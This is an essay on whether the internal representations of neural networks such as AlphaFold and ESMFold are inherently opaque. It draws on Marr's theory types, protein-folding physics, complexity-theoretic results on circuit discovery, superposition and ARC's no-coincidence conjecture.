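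A single correct interpretation of a representation shows that it was never unknowable, whereas a failed search for one may mean only that the method was poor. Failures would be stronger evidence if researchers measured how accuracy grows with the length of a description. If every description much shorter than the network remained inaccurate, that would support the no-shortcut reading, but it would not prove that no better description exists. That would require either a mathematical proof or both a known limit on what people can grasp and evidence that every adequate description exceeds it.

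The dispute over whether networks are already understood is different because it concerns whether knowing a machine's construction and purpose amounts to understanding it. Guest and colleagues and their critics could agree about every weight and training example and still disagree on this. Stein and Raidl deliberately leave the meaning of "understanding" open, so some of what they call learning opacity might vanish under a less demanding definition. A related dispute is about whether networks can help people understand the world. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, first defines explanatory understanding and then asks under what conditions networks provide it.

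For representations, too, it would help to settle what transparency means before asking whether opacity is permanent. Greif quotes Humphreys's earlier definition, under which a process is transparent to people who can break it down into modular steps, each "methodologically acceptable" alone and in combination with the others. Applying this definition requires deciding what makes a step acceptable and whether people may use software to keep track of the steps. Suppose researchers produced an accurate catalogue of 100,000 features in a protein-folding model, with a program that looked up the relevant ones for any protein. If a biologist who uses it well counts as understanding the model, then whether anyone can make such a catalogue is a question for research. If understanding requires her to hold the whole catalogue in her head, a model that needs one that long is opaque to her by definition,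 whatever researchers discover about its internal states.

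## Marr's suggestion that protein folding has no simple theory

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that protein folding might have no simple theory. His essay was about what artificial intelligence research should count as a result, and it appeared more than forty years before AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures without such a theory. Marr's suggestion may seem to imply that a network that predicts folds well has no short and accurate explanation either.

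### Type 1 and Type 2 theories

Marr divided the solution of an information-processing problem into a theory of what is being computed and why, and an algorithm that specifies how. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without mentioning any procedure for calculating it. A computer can then calculate it step by step, or an optical device can calculate it all at once with light. A problem that divides in this way has what Marr called a Type 1 theory, which only has to be found once.

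"Take the opponent's king" gives the goal of chess, but Marr thought it hardly described the problem of playing. By the same standard, "find the shape into which this sequence folds" states the goal of structure prediction but is not yet a theory of it.

Some problems may not divide into a theory and an algorithm. A problem has only a Type 2 theory when many processes solve it by acting at once, and their interaction "is its own simplest description". One can describe the solution only by listing the processes and letting them run. This is close to the no-shortcut reading of opacity, although Marr was writing about problems, not trained networks. He added in a footnote that there is a spectrum between Type 1 and Type 2.

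Marr thought that Type 2 solutions could still be understood. He suspected that the way people pick out an object from its background was Type 2, because it draws on many separate facts about images. In that case, he wrote, "one just has to sort them out one by one". Researchers could understand each process even if no single principle lay behind them all.

### Marr's reason for choosing protein folding

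Marr called the prediction of protein folding a "promising candidate" for a Type 2 theory. Many influences act on the chain as it moves in water. At each moment only a few of the possible interactions matter, but those few are decisive. A simplified theory has to leave out some interactions, and if most of them are crucial at some stage, it will omit a crucial one. In *Vision* (1982), Marr again used folding as an example, listing it among the systems on which his approach would fail because they are "not modular".

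The argument works only if the omitted interactions are decisive for the result one wants to predict. In a gas, every collision determines how the colliding molecules move next, but physicists can predict the pressure without tracking individual collisions.

Marr thought that the most promising studies of folding used brute force, and he cited a simulation by two chemical physicists, Levitt and Warshel. But *Computer simulation of protein folding* (Levitt and Warshel 1975) describes its representation of the protein as "very simple". The model treated each amino acid's side chain, the part that distinguishes it from other kinds of amino acid, as a single sphere (Levitt 1983). Under certain conditions, the simulation folded a small cattle protein from an open chain into roughly the right shape, with typical errors of 5 to 7 ångströms. That is crude by today's standards, but it means that Marr's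 example of brute force was a simplified theory that partly worked.

### How far simplified models explain the folding process

Later evidence counts more directly against Marr's reason. The biochemist David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis and Jumper, reviewed it in *A surprising simplicity to protein folding* (2000). How fast a small protein folds depends heavily on its contact order, which is the average distance along the chain between residues in contact, divided by the chain's length. Proteins whose contacts are mostly between near neighbours on the chain tend to fold faster, and the relationship holds over a million-fold range of speeds. Large changes to the sequence that preserve the overall path of the chain usually change the speed less than tenfold.

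Baker explains this with models that ignore every interaction absent from the finished structure. Each residue is either in its final position or completely disordered. Fixing a residue in place has a cost, because the chain loses freedom to move, and so does closing a loop, while each correct contact brings a gain. The balance is the free energy, and the higher it rises on the way to the folded state, the slower the folding. For a hairpin with eight residues, the first step could take place at the turn or at the free ends:

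| Contribution to free energy | Start at the turn | Start at the free ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing two residues | 6 | 6 |
| Contacts formed | 0 | −8 |
| Closing the loop | 0 | 10.6 |
| Total | 6 | 8.6 |

In both cases the free energy falls after this step, so the first step is the barrier. The barrier is lower at the turn, so the model predicts that hairpins usually start folding there. Similar calculations on real proteins gave encouraging predictions of folding speeds and of which mutations slow folding.

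But these models take the finished structure as an input, so they can explain how a chain reaches a known shape but can't predict which shape a new sequence will reach. Baker also points out that a protein's stability is sensitive to detail, since removing a few buried carbon atoms can destroy it. Marr's reason seems wrong about the broad course of folding in small proteins, but may still be right about what determines the exact structure.

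Evolution may explain why the simple models work. In a glass, some local interactions stabilise the arrangement while others work against it, a conflict that physicists call frustration. According to *Frustration In Physiology And Molecular Medicine* (2025), the stabilising interactions in a folded protein work together consistently, and natural selection has weeded out sequences that cannot fold. A random chain may behave much as Marr described. But physicists still lack a good theory of what separates evolved chains from random ones. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield, describes the unsolved half of the folding problem as whether anyone can define a quantity that measures the "protein-ness" of a sequence.

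### Predicting the final shape without the motion

Predicting how a protein will fold can mean predicting its motion or its final shape. Marr's reason concerns the motion. A marble dropped into a bowl may bounce around in a complicated way, but it will predictably come to rest at the bottom. Similarly, a protein's folded structure is generally the one with the lowest free energy, so one could in principle find it without following the chain's motion.

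Calculating the final shape from physics is difficult in practice because the folded structure is only slightly more stable than the alternatives, so small errors in the forces can make a wrong shape look the most stable. In Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers*, the researcher Dill says that with the wrong forces, a bigger computer "just gives the wrong answers a lot faster". Anyone who attempts the calculation therefore faces Marr's difficulty again.

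Related sequences offer a way around it. Take residues 20 and 75 from the earlier example of paired changes, add residue 50, and suppose that eight species have these amino acids:

| Species | Residue 20 | Residue 50 | Residue 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lysine (+) | leucine | glutamate (−) |
| 2 | lysine (+) | isoleucine | glutamate (−) |
| 3 | lysine (+) | leucine | glutamate (−) |
| 4 | lysine (+) | isoleucine | glutamate (−) |
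| 5 | glutamate (−) | leucine | lysine (+) |
| 6 | glutamate (−) | isoleucine | lysine (+) |
| 7 | glutamate (−) | leucine | lysine (+) |
| 8 | glutamate (−) | isoleucine | lysine (+) |

Half the species have lysine at 20, and half have glutamate at 75. If the two positions changed independently, we would expect both together in ½ × ½ = ¼ of the species, or two out of eight. They occur together in four. By contrast, lysine at 20 occurs with leucine at 50 in two species, exactly as expected by chance. A standard measure of this dependence is mutual information:

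I = Σ f(a,b) · log₂[ f(a,b) / (f(a) f(b)) ]

Here f(a) is the frequency of amino acid a at one position, f(b) is the frequency of amino acid b at the other, and f(a,b) is the frequency of the combination. For residues 20 and 75, two combinations each have frequency ½, so I = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit. For residues 20 and 50, all four combinations have frequency ¼, so I = 0.

Again, the likely explanation is that the two residues are in contact. A mutation that put two positive charges side by side would weaken the protein, and organisms carrying it would do worse unless a second mutation restored the attraction. Counting alone is enough to identify a probable contact between residues 55 places apart along the chain.

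Correlations can mislead, though. If species 1 to 4 share one ancestor and species 5 to 8 another, the swap may have happened only once, by accident, so researchers need many sequences from many branches of the evolutionary tree. Correlations also spread. If 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 110, then 20 and 110 will tend to change together without touching. Direct-coupling analysis, which Faruck Morcos and colleagues applied to many protein families in 2011, deals with this second problem. *A twenty-first century statistical physics of life* (2024) lists it among the forerunners of today's networks. It fits one model to all the positions at once:

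P(a₁, …, a_L) ∝ exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

The terms hᵢ describe how common each amino acid is at position i, and the couplings Jᵢⱼ describe which pairs occur together more often than those frequencies would predict. Strong couplings between positions 20 and 75 and between 75 and 110 account for the correlation between 20 and 110, so that pair needs no strong coupling.

AlphaFold 2 does a more flexible version of the same counting. The blog post *Predicting and designing proteins (3)* describes an operation that takes a vector for residue i and another for residue j in each aligned sequence, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and averages the products over the sequences. If the vectors recorded only which amino acid was present, the average would be the table of frequencies f(a,b). In AlphaFold 2, training determines what the vectors record.

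### Whether the shortcut is a Type 1 theory

Predicting contacts from related sequences seems to meet Marr's definition of a Type 1 theory. One computes which positions depend directly on each other, and does so because selection preserves contacts. Several algorithms can estimate these couplings, just as several can calculate a Fourier transform. Marr had warned that a large program might conceal a simple theory "for one or more related problems", and contact prediction is a good example of such a problem.

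The theory is short, but much of the complexity has moved from the calculation into the statistics it uses. A protein with 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and each pair has 20 × 20 = 400 possible combinations of amino acids, which makes about two million couplings for one family of proteins. Evolution has in effect tested which sequences fold, and the alignment contains those that survived. We can use the theory to interpret the alignment, but it doesn't explain why these sequences fold into this shape.

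The complexity may still be reducible. Many couplings may follow from simple chemistry, such as the attraction between opposite charges, just as most of a long tide table follows from the motions of the moon and sun and a few facts about the harbour.

Contacts also specify much less than an atomic structure. Programs that used correlated mutations before AlphaFold still did badly on the hardest proteins. AlphaFold 2 did far better, with 93 million learned parameters according to Nielsen's *How is AI impacting science?* (2023). Nobody has a Type 1 theory of that improvement. ESMFold relies even more on learned statistics. It receives no alignment, so any evolutionary statistics it uses must be in its weights.

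### From a Type 2 problem to an opaque system

Even if structure prediction is Type 2, a program that solves it need not be opaque in every sense. Levitt and Warshel's simulation had no representational opacity, because they chose its variables. A perfect simulation of every atom would have none either, even though no person could follow all its steps.

A Type 1 problem can also have an opaque solution. Nielsen describes a small network that Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained to add whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Although mathematicians have a complete theory of this problem, Nanda and Lieberum spent weeks working out that the network turned the numbers into waves and combined their phases.

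Type 2 problems support a better argument for opacity. Suppose a network correctly predicts the structures of nearly all proteins, and someone finds a short description that reproduces nearly all its predictions. That description would itself be a short method for predicting structures. If no such method exists, the network has no such description, and the no-shortcut reading is true of it.

This argument is sound, but it assumes that predicting shapes from the network's actual inputs is a Type 2 problem. Marr's reason for calling folding Type 2 was about the motion of the chain, so it does not establish that assumption. The conclusion also applies only to descriptions that reproduce the predictions. A textbook could correctly explain what each part of AlphaFold does without letting a reader predict a structure by hand. The no-concept reading does not follow from the argument either.

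### Whether AlphaFold vindicates Marr

Marr held that a Type 2 program should be judged by its performance, since "its only possible virtue might be that it works". AlphaFold works, and no simple theory does the same job. The philosopher Eric Winsberg draws a general lesson from this in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*. Newton could predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms because the fine details have little effect at that scale. In a protein, Winsberg argues, hydrogen bonds, electrical effects and forces from the surrounding water operate at about the same scale and all matter at once. Marr makes nearly the same point in his footnote, where he says that physics often separates into independent forces but folding involves several of roughly equal importance. *Consciousness as a Functor* (2025) still uses folding as its example of a Type 2 theory.

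But AlphaFold succeeded without following the chain through the decisive moments of folding, which Marr thought necessary. If his reason applied to predicting the final shape, a program that left out all the interactions at those moments should have failed. Tests on unusual proteins are needed to tell whether AlphaFold learned some of the physics anyway.

The success of a complicated program is also weak evidence that no simple theory exists. Marr wrote that failure to find a Type 1 theory "does not mean that it does not exist", and that large programs can hide the decisions that would reveal one. His judgements also changed. In 1977 he thought that English grammar might have only a Type 2 theory, but in *Vision* he called syntax "almost a module".

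Marr may have made the opposite mistake about vision, which he expected Type 1 theories to largely explain. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), the neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow argues that starting from theory worked for easy problems, such as locating a sound with two ears, but that networks trained on large datasets did better at recognising objects. This shows that learning from data produced a working system sooner, but leaves open whether object recognition has a simple theory that nobody has found.

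*Moving boundaries* suggests that the lack of modularity may come from neural networks themselves, regardless of the problem they solve. Engineers build a computer from components with assigned functions, but it is nearly impossible to say what a single node in a neural network does, perhaps because the network's functions emerge from many nodes together. But a network can have parts other than single nodes, such as the charge direction in ESMFold.

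Nielsen leaves open whether protein structure has simple principles and whether AlphaFold could help find them. He takes some hope from the addition network, which at first memorised its examples and later switched to the wave method. Training penalised large weights, and the wave method needed smaller ones. Nielsen wonders whether similar penalties could lead a system like AlphaFold towards simpler solutions that people could then extract. However, the penalty favours what is simple for a network, and few people would think to add two numbers by combining waves.

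## Mathematical results on whether a short explanation must exist

Nielsen's hope that people could extract simple principles from a system like AlphaFold might fail for several reasons. There might be no short explanation. There might be one that would be easy to check but that nobody can find. Or someone might propose a short explanation that nobody can check, because it covers more inputs than anyone could try. For example, the claim that two programs always predict the same shape covers about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences for proteins of 100 amino acids.

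On the no-shortcut reading of opacity, no short and accurate explanation exists. A proof that explanations are hard to find or check would not show that none exists, although people might remain just as ignorant in practice.

### Most functions have no short description

There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions that answer yes or no to an n-bit input, because each of the 2ⁿ inputs can get either answer. In any given language, fewer than 2ᴸ descriptions are shorter than L bits. For 20-bit inputs, a full table of answers has 1,048,576 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its table.

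A function picked at random is therefore almost certainly like the telephone directory. But nobody picks a trained network's function at random. AlphaFold 2's 93 million learned parameters take up about 3 billion bits, at 32 bits each, while a table of its predictions for sequences of 100 residues would have 10¹³⁰ entries. The network is already an extremely short description of its predictions. The counting argument doesn't settle whether a description a thousand times shorter exists.

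The usual measure here is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin proved that mathematicians can't establish that K(x) is large for any particular x. Suppose they could prove from their axioms that some string has K(x) greater than 8 million bits, or one megabyte. Then a program could generate every possible proof in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a claim, and print the string. That program would be far shorter than a megabyte, which contradicts the claim. So nobody will prove that AlphaFold's predictions have no description shorter than a megabyte, even if that is true. The same limit applies to approximate descriptions.

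Chaitin's theorem sets no limit on how long the shortest program can run, but a biologist couldn't use an explanation that took a trillion years to run. With a time limit, someone could in principle prove that no short description exists by running every shorter program for the allowed time. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, far too many to run. Defenders of the inherent-opacity view will therefore probably have to rely on evidence instead of proof when they claim that a particular network has no short description.

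A short description need not be an explanation, either. Michael Winer gives an example in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed fix every weight in the network. That description is complete and short, but someone who has it still doesn't know how AlphaZero chooses a move. (For AlphaFold, the description would also have to include the training data.)

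Winer's group, ARC, looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, and it draws on a second measure called sophistication. The sophistication of a string x is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set of which x is a typical member. A random string has very high Kolmogorov complexity but almost no sophistication, because "it's random" describes everything important about it. Many of the 3 billion bits in AlphaFold's weights may be accidents of the starting weights and the order of the training data. If so, an explanation could leave them out. If AlphaFold solves a Type 2 problem in Marr's sense, an explanation could leave out much less.

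### How superposition hides features in single units

The earlier example of a distributed representation stored two features in two numbers. In superposition, a network stores more features in a state than the state has numbers.

ESMFold's state for each residue has 1,024 numbers, so it can hold 1,024 features if their directions must be exactly perpendicular. It can hold many more if the directions may overlap slightly. We can measure the overlap by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones.

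To see how many fit, choose N directions in d dimensions at random by setting each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The cosine between two of them is then an average of d random signs, which is usually close to zero. By a standard bound, the probability that it is larger than e in either direction is at most 2·exp(−de²/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than

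(N²/2) · 2·exp(−de²/2) = N² · exp(−de²/2).

This equals 1 when N = exp(de²/4). If the average number of bad pairs is below 1, at least one choice of directions must have none, so there is room for about exp(de²/4) directions. With d = 1,024, N is about 28,000 for e = 0.2 and about ten billion for e = 0.3. Each vector in the pair representation has only 128 numbers, so the formula guarantees far fewer directions, about 3,000 even if cosines may be as large as 0.5.

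This makes single units unreadable. Each of the 28,000 directions has an entry of size 1/32 in every unit, so a unit's value is the sum of contributions from all active features, and a high value could come from any of them.

The features are still recoverable if few are active at once. To read a feature, we multiply the state by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and add up the results. Suppose ten features are active, each with strength 1. Reading one of them gives 1 plus nine errors, each typically about 1/32. The errors partly cancel because their signs differ, leaving a total error of about √9/32, or 0.09. An inactive feature reads as roughly 0, with a similar error. If we count a feature as active when it reads above 0.5, we make a mistake in fewer than one state in a hundred. But if 100 features are active, the typical error grows to 0.31, and about 1,500 inactive features read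 above 0.5.

The calculation shows how many directions could fit, but not how many ESMFold uses. It also assumes that we know the directions. In practice, researchers have to learn them from examples, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features. A dictionary of 28,000 directions contains 29 million numbers for a single layer. Superposition is therefore a good explanation of why individual units look meaningless, but it gives little reason to think that no better description is available. A readable account of the network might still be very long.

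### Finding a small circuit

Many researchers hope that a network performs each of its tasks with a small set of neurons and the connections among them, which they call a circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how much computation it takes to find a circuit. They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also occur as components of larger ones.

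A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem.

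One task is to take a network, a single input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard. The proof starts from a problem called Clique. Lance Fortnow illustrates Clique in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

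This becomes a question about a network if we use one neuron for each user and one for each friendship, plus an input neuron and an output neuron. A friendship neuron switches on only if both its users' neurons are on. The output neuron switches on only if enough friendship neurons are on, which for three mutual friends means three. A circuit of eight neurons that keeps the output on must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three friendship neurons, which leaves room for only three users. Three friendships among three people means that they are all friends. A method that quickly found the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also quickly find groups of mutual friends, and could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

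Such a circuit is hard to find but easy to check by running it on the input. A circuit that has to match the network on *every* input is hard even to check. A single input on which the two disagree would refute the match, but there may be no equally short proof that they always agree. Problems with short refutations make up the class coNP. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that comparing two circuits made of reversible logic gates is among the hardest problems in that class.

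Adolfi and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. Every network in their proof has four layers. The result depends on a second assumption, FPT ≠ W[1]. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some method solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the size of the problem, k measures one of its properties, such as the network's depth, f is any computable function and c is a constant. The assumption implies that finding k people who are all friends with one another is not fixed-parameter tractable.

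| Task | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest circuit that matches the network on one input | No polynomial-time method | P ≠ NP |
| Do the same when the depth and the circuit are small | Not fixed-parameter tractable | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Find the smallest circuit that matches on every input | At least as hard as NP, and harder to check | P ≠ NP |
| Find a circuit with one known breaking point, on one input | Polynomial-time method exists | None |

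Many of these tasks remain intractable even if an approximate answer will do. The more modest aim in the last row is to find a circuit that works and one neuron it can't do without. If we switch off a network's neurons one at a time, in any order, the output must change at some point, unless it is the same with every neuron off. The neurons still on just before the change form a working circuit, and the neuron we switch off next is one it needs. The circuit may also contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

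### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Until October 2026 many computer scientists also relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it. According to the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c greater than zero. An OpenAI model refuted it with a method whose running time, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial multiplied by

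2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough for a refutation. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation by a Claude model. A computer has checked both proofs in the language Lean.

None of the results in the table assumes the hypothesis, so they remain proven, but some related claims have lost their support. The hypothesis implied that finding cliques in a graph with m connections takes at least about 2^√m steps. The network in the proof has roughly one neuron per connection, so finding the smallest circuit among N neurons would also have taken about 2^√N steps. That may still be true, but it no longer follows from any widely believed assumption.

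The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] also has less support now. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no method can find k mutual friends in time f(k)·nᶜ, and this was a major reason for accepting FPT ≠ W[1]. The refutation removes that reason but doesn't show that the assumption is false. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

The new method doesn't make circuits easier to find in practice. It applies to satisfiability problems like 3-SAT, and rewriting other problems in that form often adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input a computer could store.

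### Why worst-case hardness does not settle the case of trained networks

An NP-hardness proof applies to methods that must work on every network, including one built to encode the friendships of Facebook users. The temporary-gap view only requires methods that work on the networks people train. Protein folding shows that a problem can be hard in general but solved quickly in the cases that occur in nature. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. Real proteins still fold quickly, because evolution has kept sequences that can.

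SAT solvers, which are programs for satisfiability problems, routinely handle large industrial examples even though the general problem is NP-hard. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat the standard solvers. In superposition, similarly, finding the fewest directions that add up to a given state is NP-hard for arbitrary directions. When cosines between directions can reach 0.2, a standard theorem guarantees success only with up to two active features, but for random directions the simple method above works well with ten.

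Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers don't yet know what special structure trained networks have. They also think experiments suggest that real cases are at least as hard, since current methods often disagree about which circuit performs a task, and the circuits they find often fail to behave like the network. These failures could have other causes, such as redundancy. AlphaFold 2's engineers, for example, had solved most problems in two ways. Redundancy may make circuits easier to find because there are more of them, but each is then a rival explanation of the same behaviour.

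These circuits consist of neurons, but superposition suggests that neurons are the wrong units. A network could have a short explanation in terms of directions even if it has no small circuit of neurons.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC has proposed a general reason to think that explanations exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In his example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would assume that there was a reason.

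In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates where each output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit C that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

With n = 10, about a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of having none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and for general n it is about exp(−2ⁿ). Some circuits do have the property for a reason. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into final ones.

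The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time checking program V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The advice is supposed to identify the structure responsible for the coincidence, but it doesn't have to prove that P(C) is true. V may also accept some circuits that lack the property, as long as it rejects nearly all random ones.

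That tolerance is important because P is hard to check. For any circuit D that outputs 0 or 1 on an n-bit input x, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its own input unchanged when D(x) = 1 and flips the last n bits when D(x) = 0. An input ending in zeros gives an output ending in zeros only if D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. Confirming that is as hard as any problem in coNP. With 100% in place of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists, including those at ARC, think is false.

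ARC cares about this because a trained network has far lower error than a random one, which is also a striking coincidence. By Gowers's principle, something in the trained network's structure should explain its success. Extending the conjecture to networks takes more work because random networks don't always behave like random functions. Very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs only if the simple function applied in each layer averages to zero over normally distributed inputs, and the most common such function does not.

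Even if it is true, the conjecture offers limited support to the temporary-gap view. "Short" here means that the explanation's length is polynomial in the size of the circuit. That is tiny compared with the 2²ⁿ inputs one would otherwise have to try, but the explanation could still be longer than the circuit. Neyman suspects that a length roughly proportional to the circuit's size would be enough, which for AlphaFold 2 could mean an explanation as long as its list of weights. ARC wants computers to use these explanations and does not expect people to understand them. The conjecture is compatible with both the no-shortcut and the no-concept readings.

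### Objections and current status

One objection from readers of a cross-posted version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that many facts about simple programs have no shorter explanation than running the program. The reply was that the principle covers only facts too unlikely to occur by chance anywhere. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. But Property P is so improbable that we should not expect any circuit to have it by chance.

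The same critic pointed out that, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC answers that a reason can be a plausible argument that falls short of proof, but the critic thought that any system of plausible arguments would have similar gaps. This is a serious doubt about a principle meant to cover all of mathematics. The doubt less clearly applies to the conjecture, since V only needs to detect that a circuit isn't typical.

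Another reader asked whether it would be an explanation to say that a network had learned a compressed table of its training data and interpolated between the entries. The reply was that an explanation would have to include the regularities the network had learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". For a folding model, these might include evolutionary statistics for thousands of protein families.

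The conjecture is unproved, and ARC thinks that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it. Many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. As evidence for it, ARC proved a similar principle for counting triangles in graphs, though it found the result too easy to be interesting. ARC also generated small reversible circuits with property P and found an obvious reason for the property in each. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a further plausible assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

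*Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal that ARC turned to in 2025, of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. The estimates have to come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC now has a method that does this more efficiently than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, on average over random weights. Trained weights are not random, however, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" in which it must identify and use non-random structure. He writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

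ARC had also conjectured that structural estimates could always do strictly better than sampling. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. The counterexample does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture or the weaker claim that structural estimates can always match sampling. They consider it only slight evidence against ARC's deeper conjectures, but it makes a simple formal test for structural explanations less likely.

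Cryptography provides the clearest case of an explanation that exists but can't be found. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. The original program would be a short explanation of the scrambled one. Anyone who had it and a record of the scrambling could confirm the explanation by repeating the process, but nobody could recover it by studying the scrambled code alone. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it. Nobody scrambles a folding model on purpose, so its weights are probably much easier to read than scrambled code, but no theorem rules out a similar effect from ordinary training.

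## What outside tests show about what folding models have learned

Anyone with a copy of a program can test it on chosen inputs, even if nobody can read the code. Biologists have tested structure predictors this way for several years, mostly to find out whether the networks have learned some of the physics of proteins or have memorised structures from their training data. A network that has learned physics should do well on proteins unlike those it trained on, and its prediction should change when someone alters a protein in a way that matters physically, whereas one that relies on memorised structures should do well only on familiar proteins. Most of the evidence suggests that the networks have learned some physics and also rely on memorised structures.

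### Folding pathways

Some predictors build a structure gradually, so researchers can compare the half-finished structures with the shapes that a real chain passes through. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, made this comparison for 170 proteins whose folding other laboratories had measured. Ninety fold in a single step, and 80 pass through an intermediate shape. The team modified seven programs to output their intermediate structures and ran each one up to 200 times per protein. They checked whether the contacts of the finished structure appeared all at once or in separate stages.

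The best of the seven programs was RoseTTAFold, a network from the same period as AlphaFold 2. It scored 0.67 at telling the two kinds of protein apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chain length alone, measured as the number of residues, scored 0.74. The team had only one AlphaFold 2 run per protein, supplied by DeepMind. Those runs classified about 61% of the proteins correctly, compared with 66% for chain length. For 11 proteins, experiments had also shown which parts of the intermediate shape form first. Of the seven programs, only EVfold, which infers contacts from related sequences without deep learning, beat chance at identifying those parts.

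In this larger set of proteins, chain length also predicted folding speed better than contact order, the measure that Baker had emphasised.

These results suggest that AlphaFold will not reveal how a protein chain folds. They are much weaker evidence about how AlphaFold finds the final shape, because a program could work out that shape from physics without following the chain's motion.

### A learned energy function

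Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested the final shape. They proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned a function that scores how well a shape suits a sequence, and that it needs related sequences only to find roughly the right region to search. They call this function an energy, by which they mean any score that is best near the true structure, not a literal free energy.

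For the test, they gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence with no related sequences. In the slot meant for the known structure of a similar protein, they put a decoy, which is a candidate structure that may be right or wrong. They removed the decoy's amino acid identities and nearly all of its side-chain atoms, because in early trials AlphaFold 2 had been overconfident about decoys whose sequence closely matched the target's. They then scored each decoy as

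score = pLDDT × pTM × TM(decoy, output).

Here pTM is AlphaFold 2's estimate of how accurate its overall layout is, and TM measures how similar two structures are, reaching 1 when they are identical. The last factor lowers the score if the output differs from the decoy.

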